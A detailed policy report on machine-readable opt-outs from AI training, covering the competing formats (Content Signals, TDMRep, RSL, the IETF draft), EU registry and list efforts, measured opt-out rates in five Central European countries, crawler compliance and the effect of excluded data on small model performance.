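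Content Signals are an extra line in robots.txt. For example, "Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no" allows search and refuses training. A third setting, ai-input, covers use of the page in an AI system's answers. Cloudflare put the format in the public domain, and its standard wording declares every refusal an express reservation under Article 4 of the EU directive. But the line works only with crawlers that support it. According to Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, Google's software ignores any line in robots.txt that it does not recognise, so a new kind of line has no effect there until Google adds support for it.

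TDMRep is the format closest to EU law. French publishers developed it through a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which has not made it an official standard. They designed it largely before generative AI became an issue, so it reserves rights over all text and data mining and has no separate category for AI training. A newspaper that uses it to keep its articles out of chatbots also refuses a company that wants to mine them for early signs of a flu outbreak.

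Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets a publisher state in a file whether an AI company may use its pages, on what terms and at what price. American publishers lead the project, and Cloudflare supports it. Keller (2026), in *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies*, a policy brief for the think tank Open Future, warns that RSL could give websites more control than copyright does. A site can set a price for anything on its pages, including pictures that belong to other people, and RSL's documentation hardly mentions the exceptions that let people use works without permission. Keller also thinks the approach favours publishers with the staff to manage licences and payments.

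Creative Commons is developing less commercial signals, which would let whoever looks after a collection set conditions for AI use instead of simply allowing or refusing it. In October, Creative Commons described these signals to the European Commission as "conditional access".

### Why there is no common standard yet

In January 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group to agree on common terms for stating preferences about AI use. The group planned to finish by August 2025, when the AI Act's duty to respect reservations took effect, and later moved the deadline to August 2026. At the end of October 2026 it still had only a draft.

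Keller, who co-edits the draft, describes what went wrong. Publishers wanted a way to refuse AI summaries that might replace visits to their sites. Developers opposed this, and some public-interest groups worried that site owners would gain control over uses that copyright leaves free. Publishers also wanted to stay in search results while refusing every AI use, but search engine companies replied that search now depends too heavily on AI to allow this. The groups also disagreed about a catch-all category. Supporters pointed out that generative AI had arrived before anyone could opt out of it, and that the same could happen with the next technology. Opponents thought the category would restrict too many legitimate uses.

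The August draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines only training and search. It sensibly defines search by its results rather than its technology. A search result has to link to the original page, any excerpt has to help the user judge whether the page is relevant, and summaries do not count. An owner who allows search still lets a search engine train models on the page, as long as it uses them only for search. A third category, for AI answers, was back in the draft by late October.

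Under Keller and Thomson's draft, a developer records an owner's preference as "unknown" if the owner has not expressed one. Keller and Thomson take no position on what the developer should do next, which depends on national law. Without a stated preference, commercial training may be lawful in Germany but unlawful in Britain. If two signals conflict, the stricter one takes precedence, but the draft does not oblige developers to follow either.

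Four large developers did not wait for the working group to finish. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, reports that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all announced support for a shared signal in late October. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, an individual proposal from an Anthropic employee, describes the format. It is an ordinary robots.txt group under a name that belongs to no crawler:

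```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The name stands for a purpose. These lines refuse training on the whole site except the press kit, which is exempt because its longer path takes precedence. Software that reads robots.txt can already parse them, and an owner who adds them also refuses any company that joins the scheme later. That would largely solve the problem of unknown new crawlers, at least for companies that take part. However, a ban under the asterisk does not count as a training refusal, so even a site that already blocks everything has to add the new group.

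As of 1 November the signal had no effect anywhere. OpenAI expects to implement it "in the coming months" and will keep its existing crawler controls, according to its *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*. The signal's scope will also differ between companies. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that at Google it will also cover grounding, in which Gemini bases an answer on pages it looks up. A newspaper therefore cannot use the signal to keep its articles out of Gemini's training while still allowing them in its answers. Microsoft is retiring an older opt-out, the NoArchive and NoCache tags, and sites that rely on them will lose that protection on 1 March 2027 unless they switch.

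### Signals that belong to the work

A photographer can also put her objection inside the picture file. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news media, includes a Data Mining field in its photo metadata standard. C2PA, a system for recording where a file came from, has something similar. CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, wants the Commission to recognise the IPTC field, because photographers and agencies have used IPTC metadata to carry rights information for more than 20 years.

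An opt-out stored in an image's metadata is easily lost. Websites and apps routinely strip metadata, as CCIA points out in *Copyright & AI* (2026), and screenshots don't copy it. A crawler also has to download the image before it can read the opt-out, whereas it can read robots.txt first.

A content fingerprint is harder to remove, because software computes it from the picture. The International Standard Content Code (ISCC) can match near-identical copies even after someone has renamed the file or changed its format. The code doesn't include an opt-out, so the owner has to record one in a registry. A developer would compute a code for each file in its dataset, including files it collected years earlier, and look it up in the registry.

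The European Commission (2025) invited bids for a study of a registry for AI training opt-outs, at an estimated cost of €300,000. *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* (Preiss, 2026) reports that the study found an EU-wide registry technically feasible and proposed a pilot. A central search tool would connect registers run by industry or national bodies. Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* reports that the registry would not store works, offer a licensing marketplace or decide who owns what. Not deciding ownership makes the registry cheaper to run, but it means someone could register a picture that another person took.

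The Commission has not committed to building the registry. *New study on the establishment of an EU-level text and data mining*, a notice from the Greek copyright office (OPI), says the Commission will consider the next steps alongside the European Union Intellectual Property Office's (EUIPO) work on copyright infrastructure. EUIPO may therefore have a role, but that role is undecided. STM, which represents academic publishers, objects in *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* that the system would be expensive and would not settle whether AI companies comply.

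The start-up Spawning ran an earlier registry, called Do Not Train, with several million entries, and also created the ai.txt format. Spawning apparently stopped operating in summer 2025, and the public can no longer reach the registry, according to Open Future's *Stakeholder's consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026). Artists who had used it would have to opt out again elsewhere. The ai.txt format still appears in official documents, including the European Data Protection Board's October 2026 draft guidelines on personal data, which advise developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt, ai.txt or a CAPTCHA, according to Rijo's *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (2026).

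The Commission has also funded a pilot register of works that are in the public domain or under an open licence. Open Future's *CommonsDB Feasibility Study (Part 1)* (2025) describes the pilot, which is due to run until July 2026. Even under a permission rule, a developer could use such a register to find material it does not have to negotiate for.

### Three copies of one photograph

In spring 2026 a photographer blocks all the AI crawlers she knows of on her own site. A travel blog has already reposted one of her pictures without asking, and a crawl archive holds a copy that its crawler took from her site in 2024. Her options protect the three copies very differently:

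| Signal | The copy on her site | The blog's copy | The archive's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her robots.txt, or another signal on her site | Yes, against the crawlers or uses it covers | No, because the blog has its own settings | No, because the crawler came before the block |
| A refusal in the picture's metadata | Yes | Only if the blog kept the metadata | Only if she had added it before the crawl |
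| An entry in a fingerprint registry | Yes | Yes, if the two copies match | Yes, if the developer checks the archive |

All of this assumes the developer looks for the signal and respects it. The last row is also hypothetical, because the EU has no such registry.

The blog infringes her copyright, so she can demand that it remove the picture, but she has to find the blog and any others that copy her work. A crawler cannot tell from robots.txt who owns the work on a site, so a blogger could also refuse training on a picture whose photographer would have allowed it.

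The archive is a harder problem because her block keeps its crawler from coming back, but anyone can still download the 2024 collection. The EU's Code of Practice does not help much either, because its robots.txt commitment covers only crawling by signatories or on their behalf. The Code leaves material that a third party has already collected to copyright law.

Her new block would work better if the archive held only links, as LAION's dataset does, because the block would then apply when a developer fetched the picture. The effect of a late opt-out can depend on whether a dataset builder decided years earlier to store images or only links, a decision she had no way of knowing about.

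### The Commission's missing list

Developers cannot be expected to look for every proposed opt-out signal. The European Commission plans to draw up a list of agreed formats. Its consultation on the list ran from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, closing two weeks after the original deadline.

The questionnaire was already out of date. It covered seven formats from a study that EUIPO had published in May 2025, and it omitted Content Signals and RSL because they appeared after the study. The seven included ai.txt and the Do Not Train registry. According to Keller, another two, JPEG Trust and the Open Rights Data Exchange, did not function as opt-outs. Nobody had yet deployed TDM·AI, which links refusals to content fingerprints. Open Future had seen only limited use of the remaining two, TDMRep and C2PA's mining field.

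The Commission planned to hold two workshops and then publish the list. CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026) dates the first workshop to 2 June. According to CCIA, participants disagreed so widely there that the Commission delayed the second. In a July reply to the European Parliament (2026), the Commission said the process was still under way. The list was still unpublished in October.

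CCIA thinks the Commission should rely on international standards bodies such as the IETF instead of trying to pick formats itself. It considers none of the seven formats fit for purpose and warns that compulsory, unstandardised formats would fragment the web and raise costs. It also complains that the Commission kept technology trade associations out of the workshops. The eligibility rules support that complaint, since they admitted associations of rightholders but had no category for associations of developers. But developers could take part directly if they had signed the Code, because the Commission invited every signatory developer.

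The case for a common standard is good because developers would have fewer formats to check and owners would not have to guess which ones count. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, likewise argues that an opt-out works only if reservations are standardised and machine-readable. CCIA's preferred route, through the IETF, is less convincing. The IETF has missed two target dates because publishers and developers disagree there as well, and the delay harms owners more than developers. CCIA is right that people can strip or alter metadata, but improving robots.txt would not protect the copy on the travel blog.

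Keller would rather have people agree on what signals mean and allow many formats. If "no generative AI training" meant the same thing in Cloudflare's line, the IPTC field and an IETF preference, a developer could record all three as the same entry. That seems more achievable than a single format, though the developer would still need software that checks all three places. Agreement would also be easier on training than on other uses, because nearly all the formats Keller compared have a category for training, but they define search and AI answers quite differently.

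### Consent after training

An opt-out signal would come too late for a model already trained on the photograph, even if every developer respected the signal. Deleting the picture from the dataset does not change the model's weights. The developer could train a new model without the picture, but is unlikely to do so for one photographer. Hutiri and colleagues add that later models may be trained on the first model's output, and by then nobody can trace whose work contributed.

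They see a deeper problem in asking for consent only at training, because a single consent then covers every later use of the model. They propose "nuanced opt-in", which adds a second point of consent when a user asks the model for something. Rightholders would record their conditions in advance, and a software agent would let the model use a work only if the request met those conditions. If no consent had been recorded, the agent would block the use. A singer could, for example, allow fans to make birthday songs in her voice but refuse advertisements and political campaigns.

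Music, the paper's case study, shows why a single yes or no works badly. One track may involve several singers, a songwriter, a producer and an artist whose work is sampled, and they may not all want the same thing. Many musicians also care less about someone copying a particular recording than about imitation of their voice or style, which copyright generally doesn't prevent.

The researchers work for Sony AI, whose parent group also owns a major record company, so the proposal suits their employer. It still has advantages over a training opt-out, but it depends on developers to run the check, and the paper criticises opt-outs for leaving developers in control. Anyone who downloads a model's weights could run it without the check. The check would also work best for requests that name an artist. A user who asks for "a sad piano ballad" names nobody, although the model may have learned to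 write one from thousands of recordings, so for the musicians who made them, the decision that matters is still whether their work is used in training.

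## How many sites opt out, and who decides

In October 2026, Lawenda searched 3,445,751 websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany for opt-outs from AI training and found them on 45,837, or about 1.3%. Many were set by a web platform's defaults, not by the site's owner. News publishers opt out far more often. Many artists want to opt out, but few know how to do it.

### Counting opt-outs in five countries

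Lawenda took the national lists of sites from Common Crawl, mostly from its crawls of July to September 2026. The lists cover only part of each country's web, from 13% of registered domains in Germany to 31% in Poland. To find out what they missed, Lawenda also drew 10,000 domains at random from the complete list published by the Slovak registry, the only one of the five registries that publishes its list.

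A site counted as opting out if, for instance, its robots.txt file barred a named AI crawler from the whole site or carried a Content Signal refusing training. A ban on all crawlers did not count, because it does not mention AI.

To work out who had set each opt-out, Lawenda compared the robots.txt files with known vendors' templates and with each other. A file counted as a vendor default if it matched a template that refuses training unless the customer changes a setting, and as a vendor option if it matched one where the customer has to switch the refusal on. Identical files that matched no template probably came from a plugin or from a list that several owners had copied. Lawenda classed the rest as individual files, although 43% of these looked machine-generated rather than handwritten.

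As a check, a language model labelled 300 sites without seeing the program's results, and the two agreed on 299. So the program rarely reports an opt-out that isn't there. The number of opt-outs it misses is less certain. A separate search of 100 likely candidates found one, which is consistent with the program finding as few as 76% of opt-outs. The labels came from a model rather than a person, so a mistake that the model and the program both make would go unnoticed.

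The opt-out rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Including bans on all crawlers raises the range to between 1.19% and 4.03%.

In every country, more than 93% of opt-outs use crawler rules in robots.txt or Content Signals. The plain-language bans that the Hamburg courts argued over are rare. About two thirds of German sites link to a page of terms, but accepting every ban that appears only there would increase the number of German opt-outs by about 5%.

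### One setting at a Czech company

The Czech rate is more than five times the German one, but 78% of the Czech opt-outs come from the default of one shop platform, Shoptet. Without that default, and if none of those shops had opted out themselves, the Czech rate would be 0.84%, close to Germany's. The gap is therefore not good evidence that Czech site owners object much more strongly to AI training. Shoptet also has many customers in Slovakia, where the rate would fall from 2.94% to 0.88% on the same assumptions.

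The refusal was also very new. Lawenda checked archived copies of 25 shops and found that the line had appeared on 23 of them between the August and September 2026 captures. A count in July would probably have put the Czech rate below 1%.

Other vendors' settings follow the same pattern:

| Vendor | Setting that refuses training | Share of the vendor's sites that opt out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish shop platform) | On unless the owner changes it | 95.2% |
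| Shoptet | On unless the owner changes it | 60.3% in the Czech Republic, 62.4% in Slovakia, 67.0% in Hungary |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Off until the owner turns it on | 0.32% to 2.09%, depending on the country |
| Squarespace (website builder) | Off until the owner turns it on | 0.19% |

More than a third of the Czech Shoptet shops lack the refusal, and it is unclear why. About 1% have a line that permits every use, so their owners presumably changed the setting. The other shops without the refusal have no line at all, and their owners may or may not be responsible for that.

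Lawenda's statistical models support the same conclusion. Accounting for which platform a site uses removes 90% of the gap between the Czech Republic and Germany and 84% of the gap between Slovakia and Germany. These figures show associations and don't measure the effect of the default. Merchants who choose Shoptet may differ from those who don't, and Lawenda identified the platform from the same file that carries the opt-out. Still, the default is by far the most plausible explanation, because thousands of merchants are unlikely to have made the same decision within the same few weeks.

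Lawenda could not isolate the effect of each law's wording, because five countries are too few to separate it from the effects of other differences between them. Czech law is stricter than Slovak law about the form of an opt-out, yet the two countries have similar opt-out rates because they share a platform.

Although the percentages for Cloudflare are low, they still represent a lot of sites. Cloudflare (2025) counted more than 3.8 million domains using the managed file. Cloudflare can also block crawlers inside its own network, which leaves no trace in the files Lawenda collected. Rijo reports in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (2026) that 17% of Cloudflare sites block AI training and that these blocks now also produce a robots.txt rule. According to Rijo's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026), domains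 funded by advertising now refuse training by default. If Lawenda repeated the count next year, Lawenda could find many more opt-outs even if no site owner had changed their mind.

### The Slovak sites missing from Common Crawl

In the random Slovak sample, 4.30% of reachable sites opt out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list. Relying on the list would therefore understate the country's opt-out rate by about a third.

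The list underrepresents sites that block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, because Lawenda built it from Common Crawl's records. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so those sites rarely enter its records. Of the sampled sites missing from the list, 2.75% block CCBot, compared with 0.35% of those on it. Opt-outs that don't name CCBot are about equally common in both groups. The managed file described in Cloudflare's *robots.txt setting* blocks CCBot by name, and 46 of the 47 sampled sites that use it are missing from the list.

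Who appears to decide also depends on the sample. Vendor defaults account for 71% of the opt-outs on the Slovak list but only 30% in the random sample, where individual files are the largest source, at 47%. Shops with Shoptet's line stay on the list because the line refuses training without blocking any crawler, while sites that block CCBot drop off. The Czech figure of 78% is probably too high for the same reason, but measuring the error would require a random sample of Czech domains.

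On the other three lists, vendor defaults account for only 15% to 20% of opt-outs, and individual files are the largest group. So platforms dominate where one of them has a large market share and refuses training by default, but not everywhere.

### Popular sites and news publishers

Sites on the Tranco list, a ranking of the world's most popular domains, opt out 3.6 to 13 times as often as other sites in the same country. Of the 131 German sites in Tranco's top 10,000, 31.3% opt out. The gap remains when Lawenda controls for country and platform, and Longpre and colleagues found a similar gap in their audit of AI training datasets.

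Large sites are more likely to own material that an AI company would pay for, and they have staff who know what robots.txt is. Owners of small sites may not know that they can object, or may want AI assistants to mention them. Lawenda did not measure owners' resources or wishes, so it is hard to say which explanation matters more.

Worldwide, 16.8% of the top 10,000 sites with a readable robots.txt block OpenAI's GPTBot, according to AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026). AnswerIndex first published 25.2%, because it had also counted sites that denied access to their robots.txt file as blocking GPTBot. Under the protocol, crawlers may treat such sites as unrestricted.

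News publishers opt out at much higher rates. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* reports that 49% of about 500 publishers block at least one AI crawler. Publishers tend to block many crawlers or none, and about a quarter block more than 20. Press Gazette covers the largest news sites in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*. Search Engine Journal reports from the same research that 75% blocked Common Crawl's crawler and 62% blocked GPTBot, but only 46% refused to let Google train Gemini on their pages.

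Publishers that block AI crawlers may lose readers. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, compared large publishers that had blocked them with others that had not, or had not yet. Weekly visits fell by about 7% in the six weeks after a publisher blocked the crawlers. The estimate from a panel of human readers was similar but less precise, so the fall was probably not just a loss of bot visits. The data stop in May 2024, before Google put AI summaries at the top of its search results, and the effect may be different now. Still, a small site that depends on traffic could have a good reason to leave its robots.txt unchanged.

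Some publishers have gone further and made their sites opt-in. Deck (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, reports that in May Dow Jones began refusing every bot it had not approved. The Wall Street Journal's list of approved bots has more than 60 entries, including three run by OpenAI, which has a licensing deal with the newspaper's parent company. Only about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers refuse all bots by default. Lawenda's method would not count such a site as opting out unless its robots.txt also barred an AI crawler by name, so a count of AI opt-outs can miss some of the strictest publishers.

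### Why defaults stick

The best-known example of the power of defaults concerns organ donation. In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be donors. Some had to imagine a state where people are donors only if they sign up, and others a state where everyone is a donor unless they object. As *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) recounts, 42% agreed to donate in the first case and 82% in the second. Changing the answer took one click, so effort explains little of the difference.

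Johnson and Goldstein suggested that people may take a default as a recommendation, prefer not to think about the decision, or feel that changing the default means losing something. A shopkeeper could easily take Shoptet's setting as expert advice. *AI and crawlers*, a documentation page from another shop platform, Maho, comes close to recommending Maho's default, which permits search and AI answers but refuses training, by calling it "the one most merchants want".

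A review of 58 later studies, summarised by Columbia Business School, found that defaults shifted decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations on average. That is a strong effect, though several of the studies found none. The difference between vendors in Lawenda's study (at most 2.1% against at least 60%) is larger than the difference in the organ donation experiment. One likely reason is that everyone in the experiment read the question, whereas many site owners never open the page with the setting.

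The experiment also had a third group, who had to choose without any default, and 79% of them agreed to donate. That result suggests which default came closer to what people wanted. Lawenda has no such group, so it doesn't show whether the owner of a Shoptet shop that refuses training would have refused anyway, would have agreed, or had no opinion. The same uncertainty applies to platforms that write no signal, because they leave thousands of sites open to AI crawlers without asking anybody.

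A default can also change what people have formally agreed to more than it changes what happens. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) concludes that presumed consent is only one of many factors affecting how many organs people donate, and recommends investing in hospitals' ability to collect and transplant them. An opt-out likewise protects a shop's pictures only if developers respect it. Lawenda notes that earlier signals such as Do Not Track, a browser setting against online tracking, depended on whether the companies receiving them accepted them as the user's own choice. It is also uncertain whether developers will accept Shoptet's default as the shop's own choice.

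### What artists want and what their websites do

The best evidence on what owners want comes from artists. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 203 artists who share work online, and more than 97% wanted some way to keep AI crawlers off their sites. But 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, three quarters of that group said they would probably use it, even though most doubted that AI companies would obey it. The researchers recruited through artists' networks, which may have attracted people with strong views about AI.

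Of 38 artists who had a personal website and already knew about robots.txt, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how. Nine had no control over the file. These artists did care about protecting themselves from AI, since 83% of all respondents had already taken steps to do so. Most of those had used Glaze, a program that alters pictures to make an artist's style harder for a model to copy.

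Liu and colleagues also examined 1,182 websites belonging to members of two American artists' associations. Over three quarters of the sites ran on one of eight hosting services. Of these services, only Wix let customers edit robots.txt directly, and only in its paid version, but none of the Wix customers had done so. Squarespace offered a simple button for refusing AI crawlers, and 17% of the artists there had pressed it. Carbonmade, a portfolio service, blocks AI crawlers by default, and every artist's site there had the block in place. ArtStation hosted a fifth of the sites and had no such default, and none of the artists' sites there blocked AI crawlers.

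One in six artists on Squarespace had used its button, while Lawenda found the same kind of setting in use on only 0.19% of Squarespace sites in the five European countries. The samples differ in country and date, but a gap that large suggests that artists care far more about AI training than the average site owner. So an owner's wishes do affect whether they change a default. Even so, most of the artists had left the button alone. Some may have been content to let AI companies train on their work, but the survey suggests that many more did not know the button existed or what it did.

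## What opt-outs do to the supply of training data

An opt-out keeps a page out of AI training only if the crawler obeys it or the developer removes the page afterwards. The main training crawlers mostly obey robots.txt, but many programs that fetch pages for chatbots don't read it. Opt-outs have so far removed a fairly small share of the text in large English datasets. Small models trained without that text do about as well on general knowledge as models trained with it, but they may do worse in medicine.

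### Which crawlers obey robots.txt

Liu and colleagues, who surveyed the artists, also ran test websites and monitored them for six months. Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted by the researchers. Seven obeyed robots.txt, including OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's CCBot. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, fetched the file but did not obey it. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for people using ChatGPT, visited once and did not fetch the file.

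Crawlers that work for AI assistants did worse. Of 23 run by third parties, 20 never requested the file and only one both read and obeyed it. But the assistants built into ChatGPT and Meta's products obeyed it in direct tests.

Kim and colleagues (2025) studied bots more generally and found, according to Hutiri and colleagues' summary, that bots complied less as the rules became stricter and that many rarely checked the file. This weakens owners' opt-outs, which usually need the strictest rule, a ban on the whole site. But some of the violations came from impostors. A crawler can give a false name, so a visit logged as "GPTBot" may not have come from OpenAI.

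ChatGPT's behaviour has apparently changed since Liu and colleagues tested it. In autumn 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues asked several AI companies' search tools about pages on two websites the researchers controlled, and logged every request (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*). For 99.9% of its page requests, Anthropic's fetcher had read robots.txt within the previous hour. The researchers saw no requests for robots.txt from OpenAI's fetcher and none they could trace to xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, so neither company's fetcher appears to have checked for a ban. Both sites admitted every crawler, so the test does not show whether Anthropic's fetcher would obey a ban.

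OpenAI says robots.txt rules "may not apply" to these fetches because a person starts each one. The argument has some logic, since ordinary browsers don't check the file either. But a browser shows the page to the person who asked for it, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also use the stored copy to answer other people's questions, sometimes for a day or more.

These fetches serve live answers, not training, but the text they retrieve may still end up in training data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) point out in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* that a company may train on its users' conversations. If a newspaper blocks GPTBot but not ChatGPT-User, its articles could still reach a model through those chats. The paper does not measure how often this happens.

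Text can also reach a chatbot through a search engine. For *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites that showed each visiting crawler different made-up details, such as a person's home town. They then asked 18 chatbots about the sites. The answers often contained details that only a search engine's crawler had seen. Once a search engine had indexed a page, blocking AI crawlers in robots.txt or even taking the site offline did little to keep its content out of answers.

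### Refusing at the server

Site owners use robots.txt to request that crawlers stay away, but crawlers can ignore the request. Cloudflare's Robotcop tool, launched in December 2024, turns a site's robots.txt rules into firewall rules, according to PPC Land's *Blocking AI crawlers doesn't stop citations*. The firewall then blocks any disallowed crawler it recognises.

A firewall can easily recognise a crawler that gives its real name, but most training crawlers that do so obey robots.txt anyway. It helps most against crawlers like Bytespider, which identifies itself but ignores robots.txt. It helps much less against xAI's fetcher, which presents itself as an ordinary browser. Chen and colleagues traced the fetcher's requests to more than a thousand networks, and in a random sample of 100, only 38 came from hosting companies. A firewall that looked for AI crawlers' names or data centre addresses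 would have let most of them through. Like robots.txt, a firewall also can't admit a crawler for search while refusing it for training.

### How much text is gone

In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre and colleagues audited the websites behind three AI training datasets. Lawenda reports that they found restrictive robots.txt rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text, but on only 3.4% of a random sample. According to *terms.txt* (2026), AI restrictions grew from covering almost none to more than 5% of the datasets' tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes, between April 2023 and April 2024.

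Later counts use FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English web pages from Common Crawl that a classifier rated as educational. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed every page whose site now barred at least one AI crawler on a list. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for sites that now block Common Crawl.

| Text examined | Date of the robots.txt files | Share of tokens from sites that refuse |
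|---|---|---|
| C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three large web datasets | April 2024 | 5% to 7% |
| FineWeb-Edu | January 2025 | 8% |
| FineWeb-Edu pages collected before 2024, from the million most visited sites only | August 2025 | Over 20% |

The 8% and 20% figures, seven months apart, are not directly comparable because the last row leaves out less popular sites, which opt out less often. Opt-outs probably did grow over that period, but the two methods differ too much to tell by how much.

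Most of this text is also still available in Common Crawl's older crawls. Developers lose new pages straight away, but they lose old ones only if they delete them, as Fan and colleagues did.

The method is simple enough for any developer to copy. FineWeb-Edu records each page's web address, so software can look up each site's current rules before a training run. This would partly solve the problem of late opt-outs, at least for models not yet trained. But it does not catch copies on other websites. The share of documents containing a 50-word run from the New York Times fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%, and many of the remaining matches were articles that other sites had republished.

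All these figures cover only robots.txt. When Longpre and colleagues also counted restrictions in websites' terms of service, the restricted share of C4 rose from 5% to 45%, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti. If European courts accept such terms as valid opt-outs, owners will have legally reserved far more text than crawlers now skip.

### News, politics and smaller languages

The loss is uneven because reliable news sites block AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared news sites that the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check considers reliable with sites it considers sources of misinformation. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reliable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In September 2023, the figures were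 23% and 4.6%.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the same pattern in 3,668 news outlets. GPTBot was blocked by 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting and 3.7% of those rated low. It was also blocked by 58.0% of politically neutral outlets, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. Both studies used the same organisation's ratings, so they are not fully independent, and a different definition of "neutral" could change the political figures.

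A second measure was based on records of which websites registered American Democrats and Republicans had shared on Twitter. Of the sites that both groups shared, 18.5% blocked GPTBot, compared with about 7% of sites shared mainly by one side. In September 2022, before ChatGPT, the two kinds of site had blocked Common Crawl at almost the same rate, around 3%, so the later gap is probably related to AI.

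It is less clear how far this has changed what models learn. In FineWeb, the larger collection from which FineWeb-Edu comes, the share of tokens from highly factual news sources fell from 0.46% to 0.26% between 2020 and 2025. The share from politically one-sided sites grew by about 12% in relative terms. Comparing the periods before and after 2023, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also report much larger increases of 54.6% for left-wing sites and 43.5% for right-wing sites, so the size of the shift is uncertain. They don't claim that blocking caused the shift. Paywalls or a change in what one-sided sites publish could have contributed.

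Two other findings are reasons for caution. First, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each site's home page under the name ClaudeBot, and 24.8% of reliable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused to serve it. For that crawler, misinformation sites are less open than their robots.txt files suggest. Second, the share of FineWeb that a model rated as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since, so the general quality of the text has not collapsed.

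A developer can correct some of the skew by sampling more from the reliable sites that remain, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest. This works for background knowledge, which many sources cover, but less well for a local newspaper's investigation that nobody else has reported.

Pages in smaller languages are harder to replace when they opt out. About half of the million most visited sites are in English, so an English page often has a near equivalent elsewhere, while a Slovak page is less likely to have one. Lawenda warns that a few platforms' defaults now affect how much Czech, Slovak and Hungarian text remains available for training, but does not measure the loss. The loss may be smaller than the number of opt-outs suggests, because many come from online shops, and a model probably learns less from a thousand product descriptions than from a few good newspapers. Newspapers' decisions therefore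 matter more. The experiments on model quality used English data, so they did not test the effect in smaller languages.

### Models trained without opted-out pages

Fan and colleagues trained two small language models from scratch, each with 1.5 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens apiece. One used all of FineWeb-Edu, and the other used the version without opted-out pages. Across ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the full dataset averaged 42.5 and the other averaged 42.8.

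The second model's lead comes entirely from one test, Winogrande, on which it scored 5.3 points higher. On the other nine it was 0.3 points behind on average. The difference is negligible with or without Winogrande. The researchers then excluded 1,158 news publishers as well, removing another 4% of the tokens, and the average score was still 42.6. They think republished articles and other sources made up for the loss.

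The model without opted-out pages did somewhat worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false statements written to mislead a model. Averages can hide losses in a single subject, so Fan and colleagues ran a second experiment. They took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on 100 billion more, either with or without the opted-out pages from one field.

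| Test | Field restored | Permitted text only | With that field's opted-out pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical research questions | Medicine | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Public health and science claims | Medicine | 44.5 | 46.9 |
| Questions from Reuters articles | News | 65.1 | 64.6 |
| Facts that change over time | News | 52.8 | 54.1 |
| School and introductory college science | Mathematics and science | 90.0 | 90.0 |

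Only medicine improved on both of its tests. This is plausible because a few large sites and journal publishers hold much of the best medical text, and many of them refuse AI crawlers. But the restored medical pages came to about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion for news and 1.4 billion for mathematics and science, so some of the difference between fields may be due to quantity. The science test mostly checks recall, so it would not show a loss in harder scientific reasoning.

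These results cover only part of the problem developers face. In the first experiment, both models trained on the same number of tokens, so excluding opted-out pages changed the mix of text but not the amount. A developer that has already used nearly all the good text it can find would also have less text to train on if it excluded those pages.

The models' small size is a bigger limitation. Fan and colleagues also wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from New York Times articles, with four options each. The model trained on everything got 28.9% right and the other got 27.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, scored 91.7% without being shown the articles. It had helped to generate the questions, which may have raised its score, but GPT-4o scored 89.8%. The small models had learned so little from the newspaper that excluding it could hardly lower their scores.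 A large model retains much more of its training data, so its score could fall further, and today's best models are considerably stronger than DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4o.

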